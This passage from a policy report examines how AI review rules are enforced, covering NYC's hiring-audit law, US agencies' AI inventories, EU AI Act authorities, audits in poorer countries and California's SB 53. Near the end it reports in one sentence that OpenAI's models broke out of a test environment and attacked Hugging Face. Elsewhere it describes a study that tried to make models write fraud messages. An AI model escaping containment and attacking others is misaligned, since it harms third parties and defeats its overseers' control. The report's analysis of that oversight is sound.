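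Many of the published audits also revealed little about bias. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. The law lets auditors use test data when real data are too scarce, and at least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. An employer may also rely on data pooled from other users of the same tool, so its audit may include few or none of its own decisions. Some employers overwrote each old audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

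### The city's enforcement

A regulator with legal powers could, in principle, find out what the students could not. In December 2025, the Office of the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial auditor, published a review that concluded the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective.

The city relied mainly on complaints. It received only two about automated hiring tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. Candidates rarely know that a tool has scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score, so few could have known they had grounds to complain. Those who did might not have got through. When the state auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).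 One caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say these involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where employers posted the results. They write for a consultancy that sells such audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with those of the law firms.

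The comparison is weak evidence about scope because the city took the 32 names from lists of employers already known to have published an audit, which left out those that had published nothing. The state auditors did look for other users of hiring tools in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, which the department rarely did. The department could also have asked the city's technology office whether particular tools met the legal test, but Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, report that it did not do so consistently. In practice, an employer's own view of whether the law covered it was usually final.

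The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had kept it to a mainly complaint-driven approach. But a regulator that waits for complaints from people who can't see violations is unlikely to find much evidence of them. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It left the scope problem almost entirely unaddressed, however, because it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had found.

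The department has since become stronger. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early interests and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the hiring law when they wrote. Their count of audits ends before these changes, so it cannot show whether more employers now publish audits.

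Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect for hiring tools in October 2027, covers more tools than New York's law but imposes a weaker duty. It applies to any tool whose output is a substantial factor in an employment decision, even if other factors weigh more. Employers only have to give notice that they use the tool, and don't need a bias audit. Cunningham and Witt note that courts may consider an employer's voluntary anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Many more employers may comply with SB5 than with New York's law, but partly because it requires less of them.

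### US federal agencies and the April 2026 deadline

Federal agencies had a poor record of carrying out AI requirements well before memo M-25-21. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University checked how far the government had implemented two executive orders and a statute on AI. Using public information, they could confirm implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 requirements. Nearly half the agencies they examined had published no inventory of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Agencies may have met some of the other requirements without disclosing it, so this result, too, partly reflects what outsiders can see.

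Agencies had more than the memo's 365 days to prepare for 3 April 2026. The Biden administration had imposed similar safeguards in March 2024, and the Trump administration kept many of them. When the deadline passed, reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with their public inventories. The main results were as follows:

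| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported full compliance; filled in the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| NASA | Reported that safeguards were in place for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed the independent review as unfinished |
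| State | Retired one pilot; listed no appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory that did not classify uses by risk |
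| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no updated inventory and did not answer FedScoop |

Even the best entries in this table are agencies' own statements, and a completed field does not prove that anyone did a good review. But the inventories make some checking possible, since anyone can compare NASA's assurance with its own entry and see that they do not match. Nobody can make that comparison for a New York employer that has published nothing.

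The inventory alone can't show whether Veterans Affairs stopped using the four systems it withdrew or only changed their label, which would let the department avoid safeguards that apply only to deployed systems. If staff stopped using them, as the memo requires for uses that fall short, the rule worked by changing a deployment decision. A visit or the systems' usage logs could show which happened.

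The missing inventories are harder to excuse. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days, so it may have lacked the capacity to comply. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, because everyone had known the deadline was coming. An agency might also be reluctant to document a tool it badly wants to keep and many people oppose. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right. But Veterans Affairs had by far the most high-impact uses to document and still complied on paper, so a heavy workload need not prevent that.

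Agencies rarely used waivers. They reclassified systems much more often, which removes all the requirements at once. FedScoop described one waiver, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Energy Department had waived the independent review but also classed the tool as not high-impact, so the memo did not require that review anyway.

In the government's 2025 inventory, agencies exempted at least about 20% of the AI uses that the memo presumes to be high-impact. The inventory lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies deemed 445 high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies determined that another 110 were not high-impact even though the memo presumes they are, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Those 110 are about 20% of the combined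 555, and the true share is higher if some of the 445 were not on the memo's list of presumed uses.

The share of all uses that agencies placed in the riskier category fell from roughly 16% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, after the new memo changed the criteria. Reclassification explains only part of the drop. NASA's list also grew from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began reporting research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 figure would be about 14%.

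### When a reclassification is correct

A presumption is deliberately too broad and will cover some harmless uses, so the 110 exemptions should not all be read as evasions. NASA first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then decided after what a spokeswoman called "thorough assessment" that they did not meet the criteria. It also said that all its uses had been through an impact assessment and that most were still in research. If so, NASA rightly assessed the risk before granting the exemption.

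One of the two uses that the Energy Department relabelled was Microsoft's Copilot for office work. An assistant that drafts emails is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights or safety, so the original label may have been wrong. The change came in the month of the deadline, which looks suspicious, but the deadline may also have prompted officials to read the definition more closely.

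A facial recognition system at New York State's Department of Motor Vehicles is a clearer case of wrongful exemption. The state's guidelines plainly define such systems as AI, yet the department excluded it from its own AI oversight policy, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*. Another state agency was unsure whether AI oversight policy covered an AI companion device it provided to older people. Both cases became public through a state audit.

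Most of the 110 federal exemptions depend on whether the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings, who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies had relied on this definition, which she found extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks the phrase confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. Most of the important systems inform a human who then decides, so it can be very hard to tell whether the software or the human was the principal basis. Friedler suggests asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision process, which is easier to answer.

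Friedler's question would also cover many trivial tools, which could do harm where assessors are scarce. Suppose a government can review 100 systems a year and has 100 dangerous ones. Under a narrow rule, the owners of 60 dangerous systems accept that they are covered, and the government reviews all 60. Under a broad rule, 400 systems are covered, including all 100 dangerous ones. If the government picks 100 at random, it will review only about 25 of the dangerous ones. A broad rule therefore needs a way to sort systems before the full review that takes assessors little time.

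### Self-exemption under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes such a sorting step. Under Article 6, a provider may conclude that a system is exempt because it poses no significant risk, even though its use is on the high-risk list. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a human has already finished, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A program that sorts incoming job applications into folders by department might qualify.

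The Act limits this discretion more tightly than New York does. A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. A tool that ranks candidates from their résumés could therefore hardly avoid being classed as high-risk, however little weight an employer gave to the ranking. A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system and show them to the national authority on request. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires the provider to enter the exempted system in an EU database. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, it can fine the provider.

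These rules should prevent much of the null compliance seen in New York, because an exempted system leaves a record. They would not help if a provider never considers whether its system is covered, or if a country's authority has no staff to read the files. There is no evidence on how providers will use the exemption, because the duties for listed uses do not apply yet.

### Ways to narrow the exit

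Wright and colleagues would define coverage by a system's purpose. Any tool that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking would need an audit, regardless of how the employer says it uses the score. The two banks would then have the same duty, and a candidate who knew about the tool would know that an audit was required. The drawback is that employers would have to audit tools that barely affect their decisions, and they would lose one incentive to rely on such tools less. M-25-21 shows that even a rebuttable presumption has some value. Agencies had to label their exceptions, so researchers know that there were 110 and can ask about each one, while New York has no comparable number.

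A signed declaration would extend this to employers that now stay silent. Each year, every employer above a certain size could declare that it uses no covered tool or explain why its tool is exempt, with a named manager signing. This would be little work for an honest employer, and it would reach those that had never heard of the law. Employers could still lie, but they would find it harder to pass off a false declaration as an oversight.

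Even a regulator with a small budget could check a random sample of these declarations. Suppose that 200 employers accept that the law covers them, 1,000 declare that it does not, and 10% of those declarations are wrong. If the regulator examines 50 at random, it should find about five wrong ones, and the chance that it finds none is about 0.5%. From five errors in 50, it could estimate that the law covers about 100 of the 1,000, so the 200 employers that accepted the duty would be about two-thirds of all covered employers. The plausible range is wide, roughly 48% to 86%, but New York has no estimate. The regulator would need a sample of about the same size even if there were 100,000 declarations. It would also need the legal power to demand documents and someone who can understand a hiring tool, and a small sample would catch only a few of the violators.

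Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register a compliant audit with the regulator before they deploy a covered tool, and requiring the regulator to publish all audits in one place. This would replace hundreds of hours of searching and stop employers from overwriting old results. But a register of audits alone would not end null compliance, because employers that think they are exempt would not appear in it. The register would also have to include exemptions, be compulsory and be open to checking. The state comptroller raised concerns about New York City's reliance on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

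Most employers lease their hiring tools, so a regulator that obtained customer lists from a few dozen vendors could find many employers that had published nothing. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 22 vendors behind all the audits they found. The law could also require vendors to tell each customer that their product may need an audit, which would help employers that don't know the rules. New York City made only employers responsible for complying, partly because a city has little authority over software companies based elsewhere. A state or the EU has authority over more of these companies, and the AI Act places its main duties on providers.

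A vendor cannot know how much weight each customer gives to a score, so vendor duties work best if the law defines coverage by the tool's purpose. A vendor's audit also cannot entirely replace the employer's, because two employers can set different cut-off scores on the same tool, which may pass the four-fifths rule at one cut-off and fail at the other.

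## Whether governments have the staff and institutions to run reviews

Even when a review requirement clearly covers an AI system, it achieves little if no official can carry out the review or judge the result. The usual explanation is a lack of capacity, but "capacity" can mean at least seven different things. A government may have plenty of one and none of another, and funding provides some much faster than others.

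| What a government needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Legal powers | Officials can ask for documents or a test, but a firm can refuse |
| A named authority | Firms do not know where to send a review, and the public does not know where to complain |
| Skilled staff | Officials receive reports that they cannot judge |
| Money | Posts stay empty and tests do not run |
| Technical standards | Two competent assessors can disagree about whether the same system passes |
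| Accredited assessors | Products wait in a queue or go on sale without a review |
| Access to the model | Assessors see only what the developer shows them or what they can observe from outside |

The EU is a good first test because it is rich and its AI Act set deadlines for several of these items. If shortages delay reviews there, a lack of national wealth cannot be the only cause.

### Naming authorities in the EU

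Naming an authority is among the easiest steps in the AI Act, since a government can give the job to an existing body. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority to police the market and a notifying authority to oversee the notified bodies. Many states missed the deadline. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, reports that in March 2026 the Commission's public list gave a contact point for only eight of the 27 member states.

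The list is a poor measure of how many states had complied. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of its eight entries (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision. It also omits Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, although a tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, shows that all four have named both authorities. The tracker gives a fuller picture for 17 June 2026, ten and a half months after the deadline:

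| Position in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities named (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One named, or a bill or announcement made (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither named (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

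By then, all 27 states had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, such as Latvia's ombudsman. These bodies already existed, and the Act mainly gives them the right to see documents. States seem to name authorities more readily when the role adds little work.

There appears to be no full count for late 2026, and the partial evidence is mixed. Poland's lower house passed its AI bill in June. The Bundesnetzagentur, which the German government chose as its main AI authority, describes a national contact point on its website (*Single Point of Contact*), but the Commission's list shows none for Germany. The Danish newspaper B.T. reported on 6 August that Denmark had still not named a supervisor (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026)). That contradicts the tracker, which cites a Danish law in force since August 2025. B.T. may have meant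 that people had nowhere to complain about the transparency rules that had just taken effect, which would be a gap in practice despite the law.

The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a state that has named no authority. It is unclear whether it has opened any over the AI Act, but a similar case suggests it may be slow. On 19 November 2026, it announced formal letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over missing authorities that the EU's deforestation law had required by 30 December 2023, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). At that pace, the first letters over AI authorities would go out in June 2028, about six months after the main high-risk duties begin. The EU postponed the deforestation law's main duties, which probably made the missing authorities less urgent, but it has now postponed the AI Act's main duties too.

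### Why some lawyers count 2,000 authorities

By contrast, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, from the law firm CMS, reports that member states met the same deadline and that the Commission's initial list names about 2,000 authorities. The list includes existing product-safety inspectors in 38 categories of goods, from toys to lifts, because each will be responsible for AI in the products it oversees. Greece's recycling agency and a regional economic inspectorate in Madeira are both on it. Financial and other sector regulators may be added.

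The eight are national coordinators that outsiders can contact, while the 2,000 are bodies with legal powers over some AI product. A state can therefore have dozens of bodies in the larger count and none in the smaller one.

Legal powers can also far exceed the skill needed to use them. Under certain conditions, all 2,000 bodies could demand the source code of a high-risk system, but CMS doubts that most of them could interpret it.

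### Standards and notified bodies

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust to an "appropriate" degree, without saying how to measure either. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such requirements into tests, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to have complied. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A provider can comply without a standard, but it must work out its own tests, which the authority may not accept.

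A member state needs a notifying authority before it can approve notified bodies, and in June 2026 most states had not finished naming their authorities. Providers in a state without a notified body can use one in another member state, but they then join a longer queue there. If 600 products needed assessment and ten notified bodies could each assess 20 a year, the last product would wait three years. These numbers are illustrative because reliable figures on the AI Act's notified bodies are hard to find.

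Delays in writing standards can also worsen the shortage of notified bodies by sending them more systems to assess. A provider that applies the harmonised standards in full may assess its biometric system internally. If no standards exist, and the Commission has not issued specifications to replace them, the provider must use a notified body.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, citing late standards and the slow naming of national authorities. The European Parliament adopted the change in June 2026, giving stand-alone systems another sixteen months, until December 2027, and AI inside products another year.

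The extra time is a common managerial remedy, but it also let the states that had caused part of the delay avoid any consequences. Raposo (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026) argues that the EU mostly gained time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Officials are at least preparing. According to Brinsa (*Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, 2026), the board of national representatives that coordinates enforcement discussed assessment before sale and cooperation among market surveillance authorities in September 2026.

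### The EU's evaluators of frontier models

The member states' delays do not affect the most capable general-purpose models, because the Commission's AI Office supervises those directly. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a September *New York Times* report that put the AI safety unit, probably the same one, at about 40 staff. The report also found that limits on staff and budgets had hampered enforcement and that the Office was still building its technical expertise.

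Whether 36 people are enough depends on what they have to do. If a thorough evaluation takes six people two months, the unit could finish 36 evaluations a year if it did nothing else, which might cover the main releases from a handful of developers. But its staff must presumably also read developers' reports, negotiate access and follow up incidents. Developers can also release a new version before the unit has finished evaluating the last one.

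The AI Office began by asking questions, which takes fewer people than testing. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

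Even with more staff, officials who receive a complete file from one company may be unable to compare it with another's, because developers still largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026) points this out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, so that developers would still make them but would have to disclose them.

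Legal powers may also start too late. According to the *New York Times*, the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Office could act on the July breach of Hugging Face. But Andrš argues that the Act may cover models used only inside a company.

The United States hosts most frontier developers and could easily afford a large evaluation body. Yet the government division that assesses new models is "tiny", has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The division's small size must reflect political choices more than a lack of money.

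### Audits in the Global South

Independent reviews are far rarer in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, searched for published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty from the past decade, perhaps ten to fifteen under the strictest definition, and no fully published independent audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Yet researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. In the United Kingdom, by comparison, a 2024 government study counted 524 firms that supply AI assurance.

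The count covers only published work, and clients often keep audits secret. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, has completed three audits in Latin America that meet their definition, and the clients released only one. If that ratio held everywhere, the true number of audits would be about three times the published count, but three cases are far too few to rely on.

One of the unreleased audits shows why a reviewer needs skill as well as documents. It examined a government model that scored 3.9 million children for their risk of harm. The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 1 is perfect, and an official who saw only that figure would probably have approved the model. But at the threshold that triggered an alert, the model missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families.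 The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data included no one of those ages.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the root problem is funding. Their audits were small and inexpensive. They also completed thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and in every system they found problems that developers could fix. They argue that auditors will appear where someone requires and pays for audits, and they want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding.

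Yet they also call state capacity "the binding constraint", which seems to contradict this. The two claims are consistent if they refer to different steps, producing a review and acting on it. A funder can pay a foreign team to assess a landslide warning system in a few months, but it cannot so quickly create an agency that uses the findings to move people out of danger.

The study's main weakness is that it relies largely on its authors' own work, and Eticas would benefit from a rule requiring more audits. It also states that fewer than 5% of employers covered by New York City's hiring law published an audit, although nobody knows how many employers the law covered. The finding that few audits were published is easier to trust than the explanation for it, because a critic could refute the count by producing the missing reports.

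### Laws without new institutions

Schwab and colleagues mapped laws and official mandates in twenty jurisdictions, but did not examine completed audits. Five researchers searched government sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026, read the original legal texts and recorded where a duty was absent. Outside experts then checked for instruments the researchers had missed. About four in five of the bodies responsible for general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology. As in the EU, governments have mostly added AI to the work of existing regulators.

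Eleven of the twenty had at least one provision in each of four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Only five had more than one provision in every area. These counts probably overstate what governments can do, because a provision may be voluntary and the counts don't measure budgets or staff. The sample includes Kenya, Nigeria and Peru but leaves out the smallest and poorest administrations, where capacity is likely to be weakest.

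### What a cheap test leaves out

In Nigeria, the lack of a testing rule may be a bigger obstacle to pre-deployment review than a lack of money. In March 2026 the central bank issued standards that require banks and payment firms to use automated tools against money laundering. Firms must audit these tools every year after deployment, but no rule specifies how to test a tool before buying it. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho, 2026) reviews the relevant Nigerian and African rules and presents a pre-purchase test for failures that general safety benchmarks do not detect.

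One study tested whether six commercial language models could label 150 messages as safe, suspicious or scams. The 66 safe messages imitated real alerts from Nigerian banks and payment apps. The study also used 160 prompts to try to make the models write fraudulent messages. It ran both tests three times: without safety instructions, with general ones, and with instructions about Nigerian institutions and fraud.

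Without instructions, Mistral Small wrongly flagged 85% of the safe messages and GPT-4o mini flagged 82%. With the Nigerian instructions, both still flagged 48%, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged only 6% (four of 66). With so few messages, Llama's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 15%, but the gap between the models is too large to be chance. General benchmarks would not have shown this gap, because they contain no Nigerian bank alerts.

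The whole test cost less than $2.50 in model usage fees. Uduimoh and colleagues therefore argue that the obstacle is the lack of a specified test, not a lack of money or technology. They propose that the central bank add a requirement for an evaluation report to its existing rules, which it could do without new primary legislation. The requirements would rise with the risk, and fraud-detection tools would need independent verification.

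The $2.50 excludes almost all the labour. A researcher labelled the messages, a Nigerian security expert reviewed every label, and the two rounds of review led to 24 corrections. One person then judged 2,880 answers to the fraud prompts, which would take 24 hours at 30 seconds each. Other firms can reuse the published test for much less, but someone must update it as fraud changes. The central bank also needs staff who can tell a sound report from a careless one, and the study does not examine whether it has such staff.

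The test is also limited because the researchers wrote the messages themselves, and only in English, although Nigerian scammers also use Pidgin. All six models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so the error rates may be out of date. The argument about cost is more durable, because a basic test of this size would still be inexpensive with newer models.

Shortages can remain after a government has set up a review process, as one school system shows. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI tools in a large, unnamed public education system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs, and the other listens to pupils read to spot early learning problems. Both needed an impact assessment and formal authorisation before wider use.

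The team had a first version of the photograph tool within two months, but then needed more than six months to arrange data collection at other schools. Internal reviewers of the reading tool demanded that access to children's risk scores be limited and that teachers have qualified staff to refer pupils to. Both tools were still in testing or limited pilots when Legara and colleagues wrote. Slow approvals and scarce staff partly caused the delays, but the delays also show that reviewers can change a deployment decision in an institution with few resources. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, especially since some of the evidence comes from people who worked inside such a system.

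### Models built abroad

Every part of a review is harder when the model is imported. The government reviewing it may have no legal power over the developer, no access to the training data and too small a market to insist on either. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe systems whose documentation is in one country, training process in a second and affected people in a third. Each company can then plausibly say that another is responsible.

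Reviewers' access to a model limits what they can find. Uduimoh and colleagues could send messages to the models and count the errors, which was enough to compare products. They could not establish why some models stopped writing scams when told to but still misread bank alerts without data on how the developers trained them. A bank can choose a better product without knowing the cause. A regulator worried that a model could help someone build a weapon would need much more access, such as a version without its usual safeguards.

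Reviewers can be denied access even when a system is not foreign-owned. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit a government system that links people's records, but could not get access to it. In Buenos Aires, court-ordered technical examinations of a facial recognition system for finding fugitives showed that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. Amnesty had money and expertise but, unlike the court, no power to compel access. A court in Buenos Aires would find it much harder to compel a developer in California to provide access.

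A government's leverage over a developer depends on what the developer would lose by leaving the country. If the government demands a local review that costs $3 million, a developer that earns $2 million a year there might withdraw, while one that earns $200 million would probably pay. Withdrawal would also hurt the country, whose banks and hospitals would lose a tool they use, so the government may not dare to insist on the review. Groups of states could bargain together, and a regulator could rely on a review done in another country, though that review may not test the local language or use.

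Rules in a large market do not automatically help smaller ones. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give full safety documents only to European customers, because preparing two sets of paperwork is cheap. Others reply that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires safety measures in the model itself, which would benefit users everywhere. Both could be right, and importing countries might get a safer model without the evidence they need to judge it.

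A government with little leverage over AI developers can still regulate the local firms that buy from them. Nigeria's central bank, for example, licenses the country's banks, so it can forbid them to use an untested fraud detector even if the developer does not cooperate. This works for risks that arise in a particular use, but it does little about dangerous abilities in a model that anyone can use online.

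Cheap or donated access can deepen the dependence. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that includes grants and free use of Anthropic's models for health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome its aims but warn that many public services could depend on one company's model and on that company's own tests. They suggest both independent evaluation of the funded systems and open tests that also work on other companies' models.

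### Capacity or political will

Wealth does not easily explain the EU's record. Cyprus, Malta and Lithuania had named both authorities by June 2026, while Germany, France and Austria had not. Estonia, known for its digital public services, had named neither. The slower states are not necessarily unwilling, since large states with many regulators have more to negotiate. Cyprus gave every role to one commissioner and Hungary acted by government decree, whereas Germany's bill had to pass both chambers of parliament and the Dutch plan divides the work among ten regulators. Malta's earlier progress in naming authorities also does not prove that it has better assessors than Germany.

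Malta is a more telling comparison because it has designated its AI authorities but received one of the Commission's letters for not designating authorities under the deforestation law. A general lack of administrative capacity cannot easily explain this difference. The government may have cared more about AI, or found those authorities easier to designate.

Comparing which steps governments take in different countries can help show whether they lack the capacity to run reviews. Assigning a duty to an existing body, letting an auditor in or publishing a finished report costs little, while hiring engineers and paying for regular tests costs far more. A government that takes the cheap steps but stops at the expensive ones probably lacks capacity. If it skips the cheap steps too, the cause is something else.

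By this measure, the unreleased audits in Latin America suggest a lack of will, since the clients already had the money, the auditors and the results. The school system's problem looks more like one of capacity, because it required a review and then struggled with staffing and data. Officials may also lack the will to take an inexpensive step that is politically risky, such as releasing a report that would embarrass a minister.

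Brazil's AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, of which less than 0.5 percent, or at most about $21 million, is for oversight and governance. A government that spends so much on adopting AI could afford more reviewers, but a larger budget would not provide them immediately if few people in the country had the skills. Job records could show whether a lack of skills or low priority is the first obstacle, since vacancies a regulator cannot fill suggest too few skilled people, and a failure to create posts at all suggests low priority.

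The EU's new deadline will better test whether governments lack the capacity to run reviews, because all 27 states face the same law and date. If states have named and funded their authorities by December 2027 but assessments are still backlogged, the main problem will be a shortage of standards, assessors or skilled staff. If wealthy states still have no working authority after more than two extra years, lack of capacity will be a much less plausible explanation.

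## Whether firms can and will carry out reviews

Firms build and run most AI systems, so they would have to carry out most of the reviews. A frontier developer has skilled evaluators but loses money while it waits for them to finish. A smaller developer may have no evaluators. A deployer, meaning a company or public body that uses someone else's system, often can't inspect what it has bought. Evidence on all three groups is scattered, so the last column of the table is a judgement.

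| Firm | What a review takes | Main cost | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Evaluators, computing power and a pause before release | Delay | The review omits a serious risk or comes after internal use, and no outsider checks it |
| Smaller developer | Hired or borrowed evaluators and suitable tests | A fixed sum spread over little revenue | No competent assessor is available |
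| Deployer | Facts from the vendor and a trial on its own cases | Staff time and bargaining with the vendor | The assessor has too little access to the system |

### Voluntary promises

Before any law required it, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders test them, and report the results. Seven companies signed the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

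The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored every company on each indicator, agreed 76% of the time and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had kept that part of the commitments. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple came last with 13%.

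Every company described what its models could do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their adversarial testing covered all the risks named in the commitments. The 16 companies scored 17% on average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and 11 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Like a missing audit in New York, it does not prove a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. Some high scores also mean little. The average for marking AI-generated images and audio was 92%, partly because companies that made neither received full marks.

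Since then, some of these promises have become legal duties for the largest developers. Under California's SB 53, they must explain how they protect unreleased model weights, according to DLA Piper (2025). In the EU, the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer its questions, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The scores are too old to show whether these laws changed what companies do.

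### SB 53's first year

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment team led by Scott Singer describes the approach behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so California trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then verify their claims. Verification is less developed. Singer and colleagues write that the state still needs stronger means of evaluating models, and they leave basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. Two contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

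A nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project, made the most specific allegation of a breach, not the state. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published its SB 53 framework in May. The company promised to rate each new model from one to three on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on harmful manipulation and on loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing these ratings for any of them. The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

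OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had published evaluations of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, an internal document it calls the foundation of its approach. It says the newer framework only explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no category for loss of control. If so, the public got no rating for that danger in the same summer that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

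A lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the missing ratings, since OpenAI had the staff to run and publish other evaluations. OpenAI may have failed to reconcile two documents written for different purposes. It may also have had a reason to avoid the ratings, because each one commits the company to particular safeguards under the May framework. If a company were proven to have broken its own rules, that would be a bad sign for compliance with stricter laws.

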